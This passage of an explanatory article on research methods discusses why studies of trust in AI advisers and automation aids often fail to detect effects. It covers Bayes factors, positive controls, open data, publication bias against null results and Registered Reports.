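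| AI adviser, willingness to return | 90% interval from −0.23 to 0.41 | One short conversation | Effect possible |
| AI adviser, trust in the AI itself | Bayes factors of 4.8 to 6.7 for no effect of its role | The AI was never wrong and gave no reasons | Question not tested |

The last verdict is the most debatable. The Bayes factors are fairly high, and participants in some conditions saw the AI correct an error. But the adviser's error did not significantly change participants' ratings of the AI either, so the experiment did not show that those ratings could change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had little basis for judging an AI that was always right.

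### What researchers and journals can change

When researchers preregister a study that might find no effect, their plan should include the smallest effect of interest, the prior for any Bayes factor and the test that will decide each hypothesis. Specifying the deciding test would have helped Zafari and colleagues, whose three tests of recovery produced different results. However, preregistration can't make up for a task that is too insensitive to detect the effect.

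A positive control deals with that problem more directly. The researcher adds a change that should affect trust, to check that the experiment can detect an effect. In the AI-adviser study, the adviser's error served this purpose for ratings of the adviser, but not for ratings of the AI. An occasional mistake by the AI would have provided a control for those ratings.

The positive control should have an effect about as large as the smallest effect of interest. If an error by the aid lowers trust by 20 points out of 100, that shows the scale can detect a large change, but not that it can detect a difference of 5 points. A slightly more accurate version of the same aid would be a better control. If people's trust doesn't respond to that, the lack of a response to an explanation is only weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

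Open data let readers calculate the intervals that an article leaves out. Zafari and colleagues offer their data on request. From their published averages and test results, readers can calculate the interval for the day after the malfunction, but not for the comparison over the whole week. If researchers can't share individual answers for privacy reasons, they should at least publish the mean, standard deviation and number of people for each condition, along with the correlations between repeated ratings.

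Researchers who do this may still face sceptical reviewers. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one of two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. They also found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its identical methods lower scores.

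In a similar experiment, described in *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, 2023), about 500 economists read summaries of hypothetical studies. They thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published than one with a large, significant effect and the same standard error. Experienced editors showed about the same bias as doctoral students. Junior researchers in a separate sample even judged the null results to be much less precise. The perceived penalty was 3.7 percentage points smaller when the summary gave a standard error instead of a p-value, which is an easy improvement for any author to make.

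The economists were predicting what journals would do, so their answers may exaggerate the real penalty. In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz tested reviewers during the selection of papers for a real conference. According to Discover magazine, they found that reviewers preferred significant results, but not by a huge amount.

Journals can avoid the problem by using Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. Lakens and colleagues recommend this format partly because reviewers can challenge the smallest effect of interest while the researchers can still change it. In trust research, reviewers could also object to a task that people can do without the aid, or to an explanation that takes a minute to read in an experiment where most people spend six seconds.

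Reviewers can distrust null results even when they judge a study without seeing its results. Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016) quotes journal editors who tried this kind of review and found that reviewers were still reluctant to approve studies that might find nothing, or to accept a null result as evidence against a theory. Reviewers tended to blame low power or poor measures instead. In research on trust, that suspicion is often justified, but reviewers who raise it before the experiment can ask for a larger sample or a better questionnaire instead of having to reject the finished paper.
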